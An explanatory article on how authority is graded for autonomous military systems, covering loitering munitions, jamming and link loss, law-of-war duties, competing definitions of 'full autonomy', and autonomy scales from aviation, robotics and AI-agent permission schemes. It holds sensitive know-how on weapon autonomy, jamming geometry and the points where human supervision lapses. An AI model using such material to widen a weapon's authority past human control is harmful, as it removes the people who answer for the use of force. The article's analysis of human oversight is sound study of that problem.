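# Autonomy levels for military AI at the edge: how authority is graded when links fail, and why full autonomy is withheld

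## What the edge is, and what it means to give a machine authority

Autonomy levels for military AI grade how much a weapon, vehicle or other armed system may do by itself. They set out which actions need a person's approval, which the system may take alone, and what authority it loses when its radio link or sensors fail. These levels matter more as military software moves onto the drone or vehicle itself, often where nobody can reach it by radio. Governments commonly say they will not permit "full autonomy", but they do not all mean the same thing by it, and some of their commitments rule out very little.

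Suppose a unit launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The target is a truck-mounted air-defence radar, which the unit believes is somewhere in a patch of farmland 30 kilometres away. Civilian lorries use a road that crosses the farmland. The operator can watch the munition's video and send it commands by radio, but expects to lose that link some time after the munition arrives.

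The example is imaginary, but something similar has happened. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, operators had sent the drone toward the station, and software on board picked the target near the end of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Ukrainian investigators infer the autonomy from the wreckage, which contained computing modules, no antennas for remote control, and unencrypted files holding terrain images and the categories of object to attack. That is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. It is harder to establish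 from debris which target the software had selected in its last seconds, and the account comes from one side of the war.

### The edge and the link

Edge computing, or "the edge", is computing done on the weapon, vehicle or forward unit itself, away from headquarters and data centres. In the example, a small processor behind the munition's camera compares each video frame with what a radar truck looks like, and no image has to leave the aircraft.

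Running AI on the device itself adds weight and heat and drains the battery. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a NATO research group's workshop report (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), predicted that any sufficiently advanced cyber-defence agent would need so much space, power and cooling that mobile platforms would struggle to carry it. That prediction no longer holds for the narrow job of recognising objects. The module in the Russian drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian part that costs several hundred dollars.

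Link loss is any period in which a human cannot send commands to the system or receive its data. It has several causes, only some of which are enemy actions.

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that the receiver is listening to. What counts is the strength of the noise relative to the signal at the receiver. With similar antennas and open ground, that ratio is roughly

J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

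where Pj and Ps are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and dj and ds are their distances from the drone. If the operator is 30 kilometres away and the jammer 3, the squared term is 100, so a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power matches the operator's signal. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help a good deal. They do not alter the basic geometry, which is that a munition approaching a defended target gets nearer to the jammer and further from its friends.

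Distance and terrain can also break a link without any enemy action. Most drone radios need a more or less clear line to the other antenna, and the Earth's curvature blocks that line at long range. The usual rule of thumb puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. For an operator with a nine-metre mast, a munition 30 kilometres away loses contact below roughly 18 metres over flat ground, so its final dive can be enough to break the link. A hill in the way cuts it off much sooner.

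Seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle has to surface, trail an antenna or use sound, which carries little data and travels slowly. Sometimes a force switches off its own radios because an enemy can locate a transmitter and shell it. This is also link loss, but the commander knows when it will begin.

Kott and colleagues warned that agents which depend on a connection for command, swarm coordination or extra computing power would be severely impaired without it. A munition that sends its pictures to a distant computer for analysis cannot recognise anything when the link drops. One that analyses them on board can keep hunting, but it has lost contact with the person supervising it, and this is where the problem of authority at the edge begins.

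### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack, releasing the weapon, and assessing the effect. In the example, these are noticing a large vehicle beside a barn, judging that it is the radar and not a lorry, keeping it in view, deciding to attack, diving, and checking whether the radar has stopped transmitting. An "engagement" is an attack on one particular target, from the decision to the weapon's effect.

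A force can hand over any of these steps and keep the others. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a loitering munition launched from an American destroyer in the Red Sea. Software identifies and tracks a suspected hostile vessel, and an operator has to exercise judgement before authorising the attack. At Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, people chose the place and left the machine to select the object. The guns that defend warships against missiles can run everything from detection to firing while a sailor watches and can stop them. A loitering munition is destroyed in its attack, so another drone or a person has to do the assessment.

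The steps are harder to separate in practice than on paper. When an operator sees a shape on a screen labelled "radar", they are deciding about the label as much as the vehicle, so whoever or whatever identified the vehicle has already made much of the decision.

Diplomats have argued over this. In November 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), in which states negotiated under a United Nations weapons convention, provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as one that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records further redrafting over two days in September 2025. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage". If a person identifies five radar trucks in advance and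 the munition picks which one to hit, the earlier wording covers that munition, but a lawyer could argue that the later wording does not. The group adopted its final report, which kept all three verbs, by consensus on 4 September 2026, as a United Nations transcript records.

### Capability is one thing, authority another

A system's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what people permit it to do. The munition may be able to find a truck and dive into it unaided, even when orders require the operator to approve every dive.

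Commercial weapons can also be capable of more than they are permitted to do. *Loitering munitions* (2023), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, noted that most manufacturers describe the release of force as under an operator's control, while some also hint that the same product could attack without one. An outsider can learn what such a weapon is able to do by inspecting it, but what it is permitted to do depends on a setting, an order or a habit, any of which can change overnight. Engineers can make the restriction harder to undo. Kott and colleagues suggested physically separating the lethal parts of a system from the parts that the learning software controls, which would leave a munition unable to attack on its own even if it were permitted to.

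The opposite mismatch is also dangerous, when a machine has authority to do something it cannot do well. A commander may authorise the munition to attack radar trucks when its software cannot reliably tell a radar truck from a lorry carrying a satellite dish.

Legal authority remains with people, and a machine's "authority" is shorthand for the actions that some person has agreed to answer for. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* divides military command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Its examples range from searching a defined area for the enemy to destroying targets in it where no civilians are present. In both cases the commander keeps all the responsibility, which lawyers on most sides would accept.

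### People, loops and orders

The "loop" is the cycle from sensing to action, which the American air force colonel John Boyd divided into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot carry out an engagement until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* when the system engages by itself but someone is watching and can stop it. With a person *out of the loop*, the system engages and nobody can intervene. Finer scales, including one with five levels, build on these distinctions.

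The phrases are misleading unless it's clear which step they refer to. The operator on the destroyer is in the loop for the decision to attack but may have nothing to do with the tracking. The phrases also describe arrangements that need a working link. If the link drops, a munition that must wait for approval can no longer attack, while one that attacks unless somebody objects can go ahead with nobody able to object.

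Forces receive two kinds of instruction before a link can fail, rules of engagement and commander's intent. Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and with what a force may fight. They are often tighter than the law, since a government may forbid a lawful attack for political reasons. Commander's intent states what the operation is meant to achieve, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer works. It is part of the leadership style called mission command, which in NATO's wording "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces that style to Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds had grown too great for one headquarters to run a battle. Armies have therefore dealt with link loss before, by trusting junior officers to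 make decisions.

The comparison with machines is limited because a lieutenant who finds the radar parked beside a school can consider what the commander would want, whereas the munition strikes whatever matches its target profile. The profile is a generalised description, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature. People therefore restrict the system to an envelope, which limits the type of target, the area, the time, the number of attacks and the conditions. States wrote most of these limits into the GGE on LAWS draft. In the radar example, an envelope might permit one attack on a radar truck inside a marked square within the next forty minutes. Setting that envelope clearly involved human judgement, meaning a person's informed decision about using force. One of the main disputes is whether judgement exercised this early is enough or a person must judge each engagement.

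### Three duties from the law of war

Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of war, recur throughout the argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains them in detail.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because of wounds, may not be attacked either. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, but a farmer's lorry that soldiers have borrowed is one only while they are using it, and a target profile is poorly suited to detecting whether they are.

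*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Those responsible compare the two beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee, but both can change after launch. A bus may stop next to the radar, or the aircraft that the radar was threatening may have left, so that an attack that was acceptable at launch no longer is.

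*Precautions* are the practical steps: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and method that endanger civilians least, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military needs into account. Link loss most directly affects the duty to cancel, because an operator who can't see the bus or reach the munition can't call off the attack.

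These duties bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals. A machine can help people to meet them, but it cannot owe them.

### What people mean by "full autonomy"

The Congressional Research Service noted that no single definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is universally accepted. Adding "fully" has increased the confusion, since the same weapon can count as fully autonomous under some meanings of the term but not others. The table applies these meanings to the example munition when it has lost its link and is still searching inside its envelope.

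| What makes a weapon "fully" autonomous | Where the idea appears | Does the munition qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| It selects and attacks targets without human intervention once activated | ICRC and GGE on LAWS definitions of an autonomous weapon; the official US definition is close | Yes |
| It completes its attack with no operator guiding it | Press reports | Yes |
| It understands higher-level intent | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | No |
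| It can change its own rules of operation | France | No |
| It has five extreme features at once | China | No |

The first meaning is very broad. A land mine qualifies under the ICRC definition, and states were already regulating automatic sea mines in 1907. A weapon does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. But it can still fit the GGE on LAWS description if the target's parameters are set in advance. The United States likewise told the United Nations that the important question is which function people rely on the machine to perform. It saw no use in a definition based on "levels" of autonomy or on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

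Journalists tend to use the phrase "fully autonomous" loosely. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) applies it to the Zaporizhzhia strike, although people had chosen the petrol station as the target.

The remaining definitions are so strict that hardly any real weapon meets them. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* treats the British wording of 2011 as a distraction, arguing that no state would want a weapon whose actions it could not predict. China's definition is the narrowest. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, lists the five features that China proposed in 2018: a lethal payload, no human intervention during the entire task, no way of terminating the device, killing regardless of conditions or targets, and an ability to learn and expand its functions by itself. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points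 out that a system must have all five at once before China would prohibit it outright. A weapon with an off switch would therefore escape the prohibition. The fourth feature also describes an indiscriminate weapon, which the law of war already forbids.

Much of the disagreement about full autonomy comes from mixing these meanings, so a diplomat who promises never to field a fully autonomous weapon and a reporter who writes that one has just killed three people may both be correct. Here, "full autonomy" means that a system selects and engages targets without approval, supervision or a human-set envelope, or that it may change its own envelope. By that standard, the Zaporizhzhia drone was not fully autonomous, because people had fixed where it would go and what kind of object it would look for.

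## Scales of autonomy and what each level permits

Published scales of autonomy have four to eleven levels and were designed for uses as different as underwater robot arms and office software. The five levels below grade only who may start an attack and who may stop it, the differences that matter most for a weapon. They are a summary for comparing the scales and have no official standing.

| Level | What the machine may do | What the person does | Military example |
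|---|---|---|---|
| 1, advise | Observe, label and recommend | Decides and carries out the attack | Software that ranks threats for a commander |
| 2, act on approval | Carry out an attack once a person has approved that attack | Approves or refuses each engagement | The loitering munition launched from an American destroyer in the Red Sea |
| 3, act under supervision | Select and engage targets by itself | Watches and can stop it | A warship's anti-missile guns in automatic mode |
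| 4, act within an envelope | Select and engage targets inside human-set limits | Sets the limits beforehand and cannot intervene afterwards | Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars in an area programmed before launch |
| 5, full autonomy | Select and engage targets with no approval, supervision or envelope, or change its own envelope | Nothing, once the system is running | None known in service |

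The munition searching for the air-defence radar could operate at any of these levels. At Level 1 it sends back a picture with a truck boxed and labelled "radar", and the operator steers the dive. At Level 2 the operator approves an attack on that truck and the munition flies the dive itself. At Level 3 it dives unless the operator calls it off. At Level 4 nobody can call it off, but it may attack only one radar truck, inside the marked square, within the next forty minutes. At Level 5 it could move on to the next valley if the square is empty, or begin treating radio masts as targets.

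The five cases could use identical hardware and differ only in what the system is permitted to do. The permissions at the first three levels assume a working link. Level 3 also assumes that the operator has enough time to use the link, since two seconds' warning of a dive is hardly enough to supervise it.

### From underwater arms to four separate scores

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people operate remote-controlled submersibles and how the operator's job changes as the computer takes on more of it. The levels are usually quoted in a wording from 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at 3 a short list and at 4 a single suggestion, but the person still decides and acts. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person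 approves. At 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. From 7 to 9 it acts without waiting, and reports afterwards always at 7, only when asked at 8, and only when it decides to at 9. At 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

For weapons, the important step is from level 5 to level 6, where an operator's silence changes from preventing the attack to allowing it. The steps from levels 7 to 9 mattered to someone managing a robot arm all day but matter much less for a munition that destroys itself in the attack.

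The scale does not account for a system's operating envelope, the limits on where and for how long it may act. A munition confined to one square of farmland for forty minutes and one that could roam a whole province for a week could both be rated level 7. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) similarly criticized the model for ignoring the mission and the complexity of the surroundings. Critics also objected that the scale did not help designers choose a level, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

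In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. If the radar munition scans the farmland and labels vehicles unaided but needs the operator's approval before it dives, it would score high on acquisition, analysis and execution, but no more than 5 on the decision. A single overall number would hide the low decision score, which a lawyer would ask about.

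Scoring each step separately can still overstate the operator's role, because an operator who sees only the software's label contributes less to the decision than a low autonomy score for that step suggests.

### A pilot's contracts with the aircraft

The British PACT scheme, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks, came out of a Ministry of Defence project on helping overloaded fighter pilots. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper presented in 2002, set out its six levels:

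- *Commanded* (0): the pilot does the task and the computer has no autonomy.
- *At call* (1): the computer gives advice if the pilot asks.
- *Advisory* (2): it volunteers advice.
- *In support* (3): it gives advice and acts if the pilot authorises the action.
- *Direct support* (4): it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
- *Automatic* (5): it performs the task, and the pilot can interrupt.

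The names of the middle levels are army terms for the kinds of support one unit gives another. Taylor and colleagues chose these terms because military users already understood them.

PACT grades each task separately, so the same aircraft can be at several levels at once. Before take-off the pilot agrees a "contract" for each task, which sets its normal level and when that level may change. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the release of chaff, strips of metallised material that confuse enemy radar, is normally set to automatic. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may fall only to 4, 2 or 0, and the pilot can look up the reason. The pilot can also change levels in flight with a switch on the controls, a touch screen or a spoken command.

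This is close to what a weapon at the edge needs, because the machine's authority changes in flight but only by rules that a person accepted beforehand. But the rules can also increase that authority. If the pilot becomes too disoriented to recover, the proposed contracts move the flight controls and defensive systems to direct support, where the computer acts unless the pilot objects. A pilot who has blacked out cannot object, yet the display would still show the machine as supervised, as it would for a Level 3 munition that had just lost its link.

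Taylor and colleagues knew this was sensitive. Aircrew had given earlier "safety net" systems a guarded welcome, and the idea of overriding the pilot had "proved hard to sell". The pilot can still interrupt at PACT's top level, so that level would correspond to Level 3 if applied to an engagement.

### Scales that measure skill

American work on drones mostly measured how much the machine could do. The US Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels, which its research laboratory drew up around 2000, run from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, a fully autonomous one. An aircraft moves up the scale by flying a planned mission, coping with faults, coordinating with other aircraft and eventually making sense of the battle around it. "Fully autonomous" here describes the aircraft's ability, so a drone could reach the upper levels and still need a person's approval for every shot, or carry no weapons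 at all.

The ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was designed to be more exact. It scores a system on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the human interface, which is roughly how much the system can do without its operator. Mercier and colleagues objected that the result is hard to interpret because it combines many different kinds of measurement, and that someone still has to judge how to weight each task.

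A small calculation shows why the combined result is a problem. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 10 and the overall score is a weighted average,

A = w₁M + w₂E + w₃H

where M, E and H are the scores for mission, environment and independence from the operator, and the weights add up to 1. A munition that hunts one type of radar over empty desert, entirely alone, might score 3, 2 and 10. Another follows several vehicles through a town but needs approval for each attack, and might score 6, 7 and 2. With equal weights both come out at 5. These scores are invented, but any average allows the same thing to happen, and here it has given one number to a Level 4 weapon and a Level 2 weapon.

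The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems used four levels: human operated, human delegated, human supervised and fully autonomous. A delegated system runs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on. A supervised system can start actions itself, but only within the tasks it has been given. A fully autonomous system turns goals set by people into tasks without further human involvement. A person could still step in during an emergency or change the goals, perhaps after a long delay. This is much weaker than full autonomy at Level 5, because people still supply the goals and, at least on paper, can intervene.

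Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, found the Pentagon's drone categories of no use here because they sort aircraft mainly by take-off weight. Such categories help with sharing airspace, but a pilot cannot use them to predict how a robotic wingman will behave. Their alternative has five levels in each of three areas: flying and navigating; mission tasks such as managing sensors and releasing weapons; and working with other aircraft. They expect a human flight lead to supervise the drone's manoeuvres and step in only when necessary, but to "verify and exercise consent to any weapons employment", which keeps engagements at Level 2.

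### Scales that grade permission

Recent scales for software agents, programs that plan a task and use other software to carry it out, start from what the program is allowed to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can still shut the agent down in an emergency, so even the top of this scale is nearer to Level 3 than to Level 5.

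Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the same distinction into a procedure. They all work for ExxonMobil, and the scheme is for company software. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, which fixes the highest permission it could receive, from A1 to A5. They then check whether the risk at that permission is acceptable, and if it isn't, they check the next level down. An agent whose risk is unacceptable even at A1 goes back for redesign.

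At A1, the person is "hands on" and calls the agent for one small job at a time. At A2, the agent gives advice. At A3, "eyes on", it acts while a person supervises. At A4, "mind on", people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve each step. At A5, "mind off", people write the policies in advance, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

A3 looks like Level 3 but is stricter in one respect. An agent at A3 needs approval for its actions unless they are reversible or some other safeguard limits the harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can undo, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. A munition's dive, like a command to the plant, can't be undone, so at A3 a person would normally have to approve it, as at Level 2. A5 also allows less autonomy than its nickname suggests, because the agent stays inside boundaries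 that people set, which makes it equivalent to Level 4 on the military scale.

In that procedure, the level does not change until somebody reviews it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposed a way for authority to shrink and recover while the agent is working. A person sets a ceiling, and below it the agent's authority at any moment depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions. Shajari's example is a trading program tested in calm markets. When a market crashes, the test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the program loses its authority to trade freely. It may have to trade in smaller amounts, ask for approval, or only make recommendations. If the evidence applies again, the program's authority can return, though never above the ceiling.

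Each change of authority also gets a new version number. An order approved under version 41 but still queued when version 42 begins is rejected at the last gate before it takes effect. Similarly, the radar munition's permission to attack without approval would depend on a recognition test done in clear weather. When fog comes in, the test no longer supports that permission, which should lapse even if it was granted only ten minutes earlier. Shajari tested the mechanism only with a simulated stockbroker. A munition would need the last gate on board and a reliable way to detect fog.

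*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a September 2026 proposal from the company Wybe Labs, grades civilian robots in places such as hospitals, care homes and warehouses from A0, remote control, to A5, open autonomy. Robots must earn permissions, each of which covers one robot doing one kind of task at one site. To earn A3 for work close to people in an institution, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400. If its record slips below the required standard, it automatically drops a level. A robot that keeps learning on site can never go above A3. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals, and nobody has yet validated them.

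A5 means operating with neither supervision nor an envelope, which is full autonomy in the same sense as Level 5. No robot can qualify for it, because Eide and Holt deliberately define no route to it. They think the available evidence cannot support such operation.

The scheme would be awkward to apply to munitions. A loitering munition attacks only once, so its record would have to come from other copies of the same software, and a record from one front might be weak evidence of how it would perform on another. Eide and Holt already refuse to count hours in a hospital toward permission to work in a private home.

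The Brazilian proposal is military, but it is a concept paper by researchers at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology and not the policy of the armed forces. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, set permission by the type of work an agent does:

- *Administrative:* the most freedom, to search and combine non-sensitive data such as maintenance records, but only to produce reports.
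- *Strategic:* analyses and scenarios, with every decision left to generals and the defence ministry.
- *Operational:* proposed courses of action, subject to the commander's approval.
- *Tactical:* immediate alerts and suggestions from live sensor data, with anything that affects a weapon under direct human control.

An agent therefore has the least freedom where it has the fastest data. The architecture excludes autonomous attacks, but it is less clear whether it caps the agent at Level 1 or Level 2. The rule for tactical work limits the agent to suggestions, which is Level 1. However, the design also requires a person to approve recommendations before they affect weapons. If the software then carried out the approved attack, that would be Level 2.

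The top of one scale can be in the middle of another, as this comparison shows.

| Scale | What it grades | What the top level means | Nearest level for an engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of 1978 | Who decides, and who is told | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | 4 or 5, depending on whether limits exist |
| PACT | Help with each of a pilot's tasks | The computer does the task and the pilot can interrupt | 3 |
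| Air Force control levels | Skill | The aircraft can manage without a pilot | None |
| ALFUS | Mission, environment and independence | The highest combined score | None |
| Pentagon roadmap, 2011 | Who turns goals into tasks | The system pursues human goals; a person may be able to intervene late | 3 or 4 |
| User roles for AI agents | The user's involvement | The user observes and keeps an emergency stop | 3 |
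| Allowed Autonomy Levels | Permission | The agent acts within policies set beforehand | 4 |
| Civilian robotics scheme | Permission for one robot, task and site | No supervision and no envelope, with no route to approval | 5 |
| Brazilian proposal | Permission by type of work | No single top level; people control weapons directly | 1 or 2 |

A promise to stay below the top level could therefore forbid only Level 5 on one scale and everything above Level 2 on another.

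### Whether a single number misleads

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping levels of autonomy. It thought they drew attention to the computer rather than to how people and computers divide the work, which changes from one function to the next and during a mission. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (2020), an article about work by a Lockheed Martin team, quotes the board's complaint that autonomy is "often misunderstood as occurring at the vehicle scale". The article gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs much less skill if the stop sign broadcasts its own position. In the same way, the radar munition could be fairly simple if another drone found the truck and sent it the coordinates, so grading the munition alone would miss most of what the software was doing.

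Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, separates three things that a single scale combines: the person's relationship to the machine, the machine's sophistication, and the task it is performing. A land mine, for example, is extremely simple but free of human control once laid. Software that identifies radars in satellite photographs may be very sophisticated and have no authority over anything. Ranking the two on one scale requires deciding whether independence or intelligence counts for more, and there is no good reason to choose either. The Lockheed Martin team also uses three dimensions, but its three are independence, intelligence, and collaboration with people and other machines.

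Levels can also be too rigid. Mercier and colleagues object that designers fix the levels in advance, along with who does what at each one, so people and machines cannot share a task in a way nobody foresaw. One alternative is to give the machine a list of rules, such as one to consult the operator about where to land in a medical emergency. They point out that this takes a great many rules, and some will conflict.

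Shajari's mathematics makes the objection precise. One grant of authority is no more permissive than another only if it is no more permissive in *every* respect. Suppose one envelope allows a single attack anywhere in 25 square kilometres, and another allows three attacks in 4 square kilometres, both for forty minutes. Neither contains the other, so they cannot be ranked. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order, but a numbered scale forces a ranking on every pair.

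Commanders and lawyers reply that crews need an order they can understand quickly, and that an investigator needs to be able to establish afterwards whether anyone broke it. "Situational understanding: 6" is no use for either purpose. Penney and colleagues write that without a shared vocabulary, pilots and engineers misunderstand each other, and pilots come to distrust aircraft whose behaviour nobody has explained to them in familiar terms. This supports a common language more than a single number, since their own framework gives each aircraft a level in each of three areas.

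A label can be both short and checkable if it covers only the engagement. An attack is at Level 1 if a person approved that particular attack and carried it out, and at Level 2 if a person approved it but the system carried it out. It is at Level 3 if nobody approved it but someone watching could have stopped it. If nobody could have stopped it either, it is at Level 4 if people had set limits that the system could not change, and at Level 5 if they had not. The approval log, the radio link record and the mission file should provide most of the information needed to assign a level, provided that somebody kept them and the records stored on the munition survived.

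The board's criticism is convincing against a score for a whole vehicle but much weaker against a label for one function. The United States also preferred to look at functions when it addressed the United Nations. A function's label still doesn't specify the envelope. Forty minutes over a patch of farmland and a month over an entire province are both Level 4, although the second leaves far more time for civilians to move into the area, so an order that grants Level 4 also has to specify the envelope.

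## What happens to authority when the link or the sensors fail

A munition ordered to operate at Level 2 or Level 3 does so only while someone can reach it by radio. Suppose the link drops while the munition is circling over the farmland, looking for the air-defence radar.

At Level 1, the munition can no longer take part in an attack. Its software may still find a truck and label it "radar", but the operator can't see the label or steer the dive. The munition can only observe, and report anything it finds if the link comes back.

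At Level 2, the system cannot start new attacks after the link fails, because the operator can no longer send the approval each one needs. An attack approved just before the failure is harder to handle. If a munition is two seconds into its dive toward an approved truck, finishing the dive would keep it within Level 2, but nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up. Whoever writes the orders therefore has to decide how long an approval lasts. An approval that covers one tracked vehicle for ten seconds delegates much less authority than one that covers "the radar" until further notice.

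Level 3 changes the most when the link fails, because the operator needs it to watch and object. The munition can fall back to requiring permission, which it cannot receive, so it stops attacking. Or it can continue attacking with nobody able to stop it, which is Level 4 even if the order still says Level 3. If the supervisor was the only limit on the weapon and nobody wrote an envelope, it now has no limits, which is Level 5. A force that wants its Level 3 weapons to keep fighting through jamming has to write the envelope before launch.

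If the link fails at Level 4, the munition continues, because its orders already assumed that nobody could intervene. (Whether limits set that early count as human judgement is a separate dispute.) But it still needs its sensors. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing), the munition may be two kilometres outside its square while its software calculates that it is inside.

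A link can also fail in only one direction. Jamming disrupts the receiver, and the munition is much closer to the jammer than the operator is. The munition may stop receiving commands while its video still reaches the operator, who can watch the attack but can't stop it. Live video is therefore poor evidence that the operator can still supervise the attack. The munition's recent acknowledgement of a command is better evidence.

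### What drones already do

Unarmed drones follow preset rules when they lose contact. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024) gives the sequence for the company's X10, a small quadcopter. The aircraft tries to reconnect and starts a timer, whose length the operator can set. Until the timer runs out, it continues any automated task, or hovers if someone was flying it by hand. Then it follows the return plan the operator chose before take-off, and lands.

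The free autopilot programs ArduPilot and PX4 offer more choices. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the owner of a multi-rotor drone can set it to do nothing, land at once or return when the link fails, and can also have it ignore the lost link during an automatic mission. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists options that include loitering, returning, landing and terminating the flight. The drone usually holds briefly first in case the signal comes back.

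For a loitering munition, these amount to four behaviours:

- *Return* saves the weapon, but it brings a live warhead back toward friendly troops, and some munitions cannot land.
- *Loiter* gives the link time to recover and uses up the battery.
- *Continue* means carrying on with the mission.
- *Abort* ends the flight, for example by steering the munition into empty ground.

"Continue" is the dangerous word in that list because it is ambiguous for an armed drone. A survey drone told to continue takes more photographs, but an armed one could either fly the rest of its search pattern or attack whatever it finds, so its orders have to specify which.

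The delay before the fallback starts also needs to be set carefully. PX4's manual warns that, until the loss registers, the vehicle keeps flying on the last stick command it received. It also suggests a longer delay on long-range flights, so that a brief dropout doesn't end the mission. That is sensible for flying, but a munition moving at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in a ten-second delay, and if it behaves like the X10, it will continue its task during that time. An armed drone needs at least two timers, a long one for navigation and one close to zero for new attacks.

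Failures often happen together, since a jammer that blocks the radio may also block satellite navigation. When failures trigger different actions, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* specifies the more severe one, so if one failure triggers a return and another a landing, the drone lands.

A lost-link plan also lets other people know what the aircraft will do. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, an aviation reference page, describes a plan that includes a route, points to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft. Some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that the link is lost. A munition over enemy territory can hardly broadcast its planned route, but friendly units beneath it still need to know in advance where it will go.

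### Writing the limits down before departure

An envelope still applies after the link fails only if it is stored on board in a form that software can check, which an instruction like "avoid civilian traffic" is not.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on this problem for underwater vehicles, which are often out of contact. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) describes their Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. A mission in this language is a set of goals from a fixed list, which had twelve entries in 2020, including search, patrol, jam, mark a target and attack. In one example mission, a vehicle searches area A, then takes an environmental sample there if the search succeeds or goes on to area B if it fails. Every goal specifies the next step after success and after failure, so the vehicle never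 has to work out its own next step. A goal can also end in an exception, a rarer outcome that can cover cases where the vehicle is about to break a limit.

Written this way, the radar munition's orders might be to search the marked square and attack a radar truck if one appears. If none has appeared after forty minutes, or if the position error ever exceeds 50 metres, the munition would fly to the disposal point.

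Software then checks the orders before launch. The designers wrote rules in formal logic, such as one that a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a reasoning program looks for contradictions. It could catch an order to search an area that the same order puts off limits. Two rules matter especially for weapons. A vehicle may take on a mission only if it can accomplish every goal in it and identify every constraint attached to it. An order to stay 200 metres from any school should therefore fail if the munition has no map of schools and cannot recognise one. The designers could not express either rule in the logic they had chosen, so something else has to check both.

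Brutzman also proposes that an officer should be able to read the mission and say that their own team could carry it out. If the officer can't, the mission probably needs rewriting. In the same presentation, Brutzman accepts machine learning for recognising objects but not for following rules of engagement. The group was then still building and testing sample missions, including the rescue of a sailor who had fallen overboard. A logical check of the orders doesn't check the facts behind them, so a consistent mission can still rely on a map that leaves out a school opened last year.

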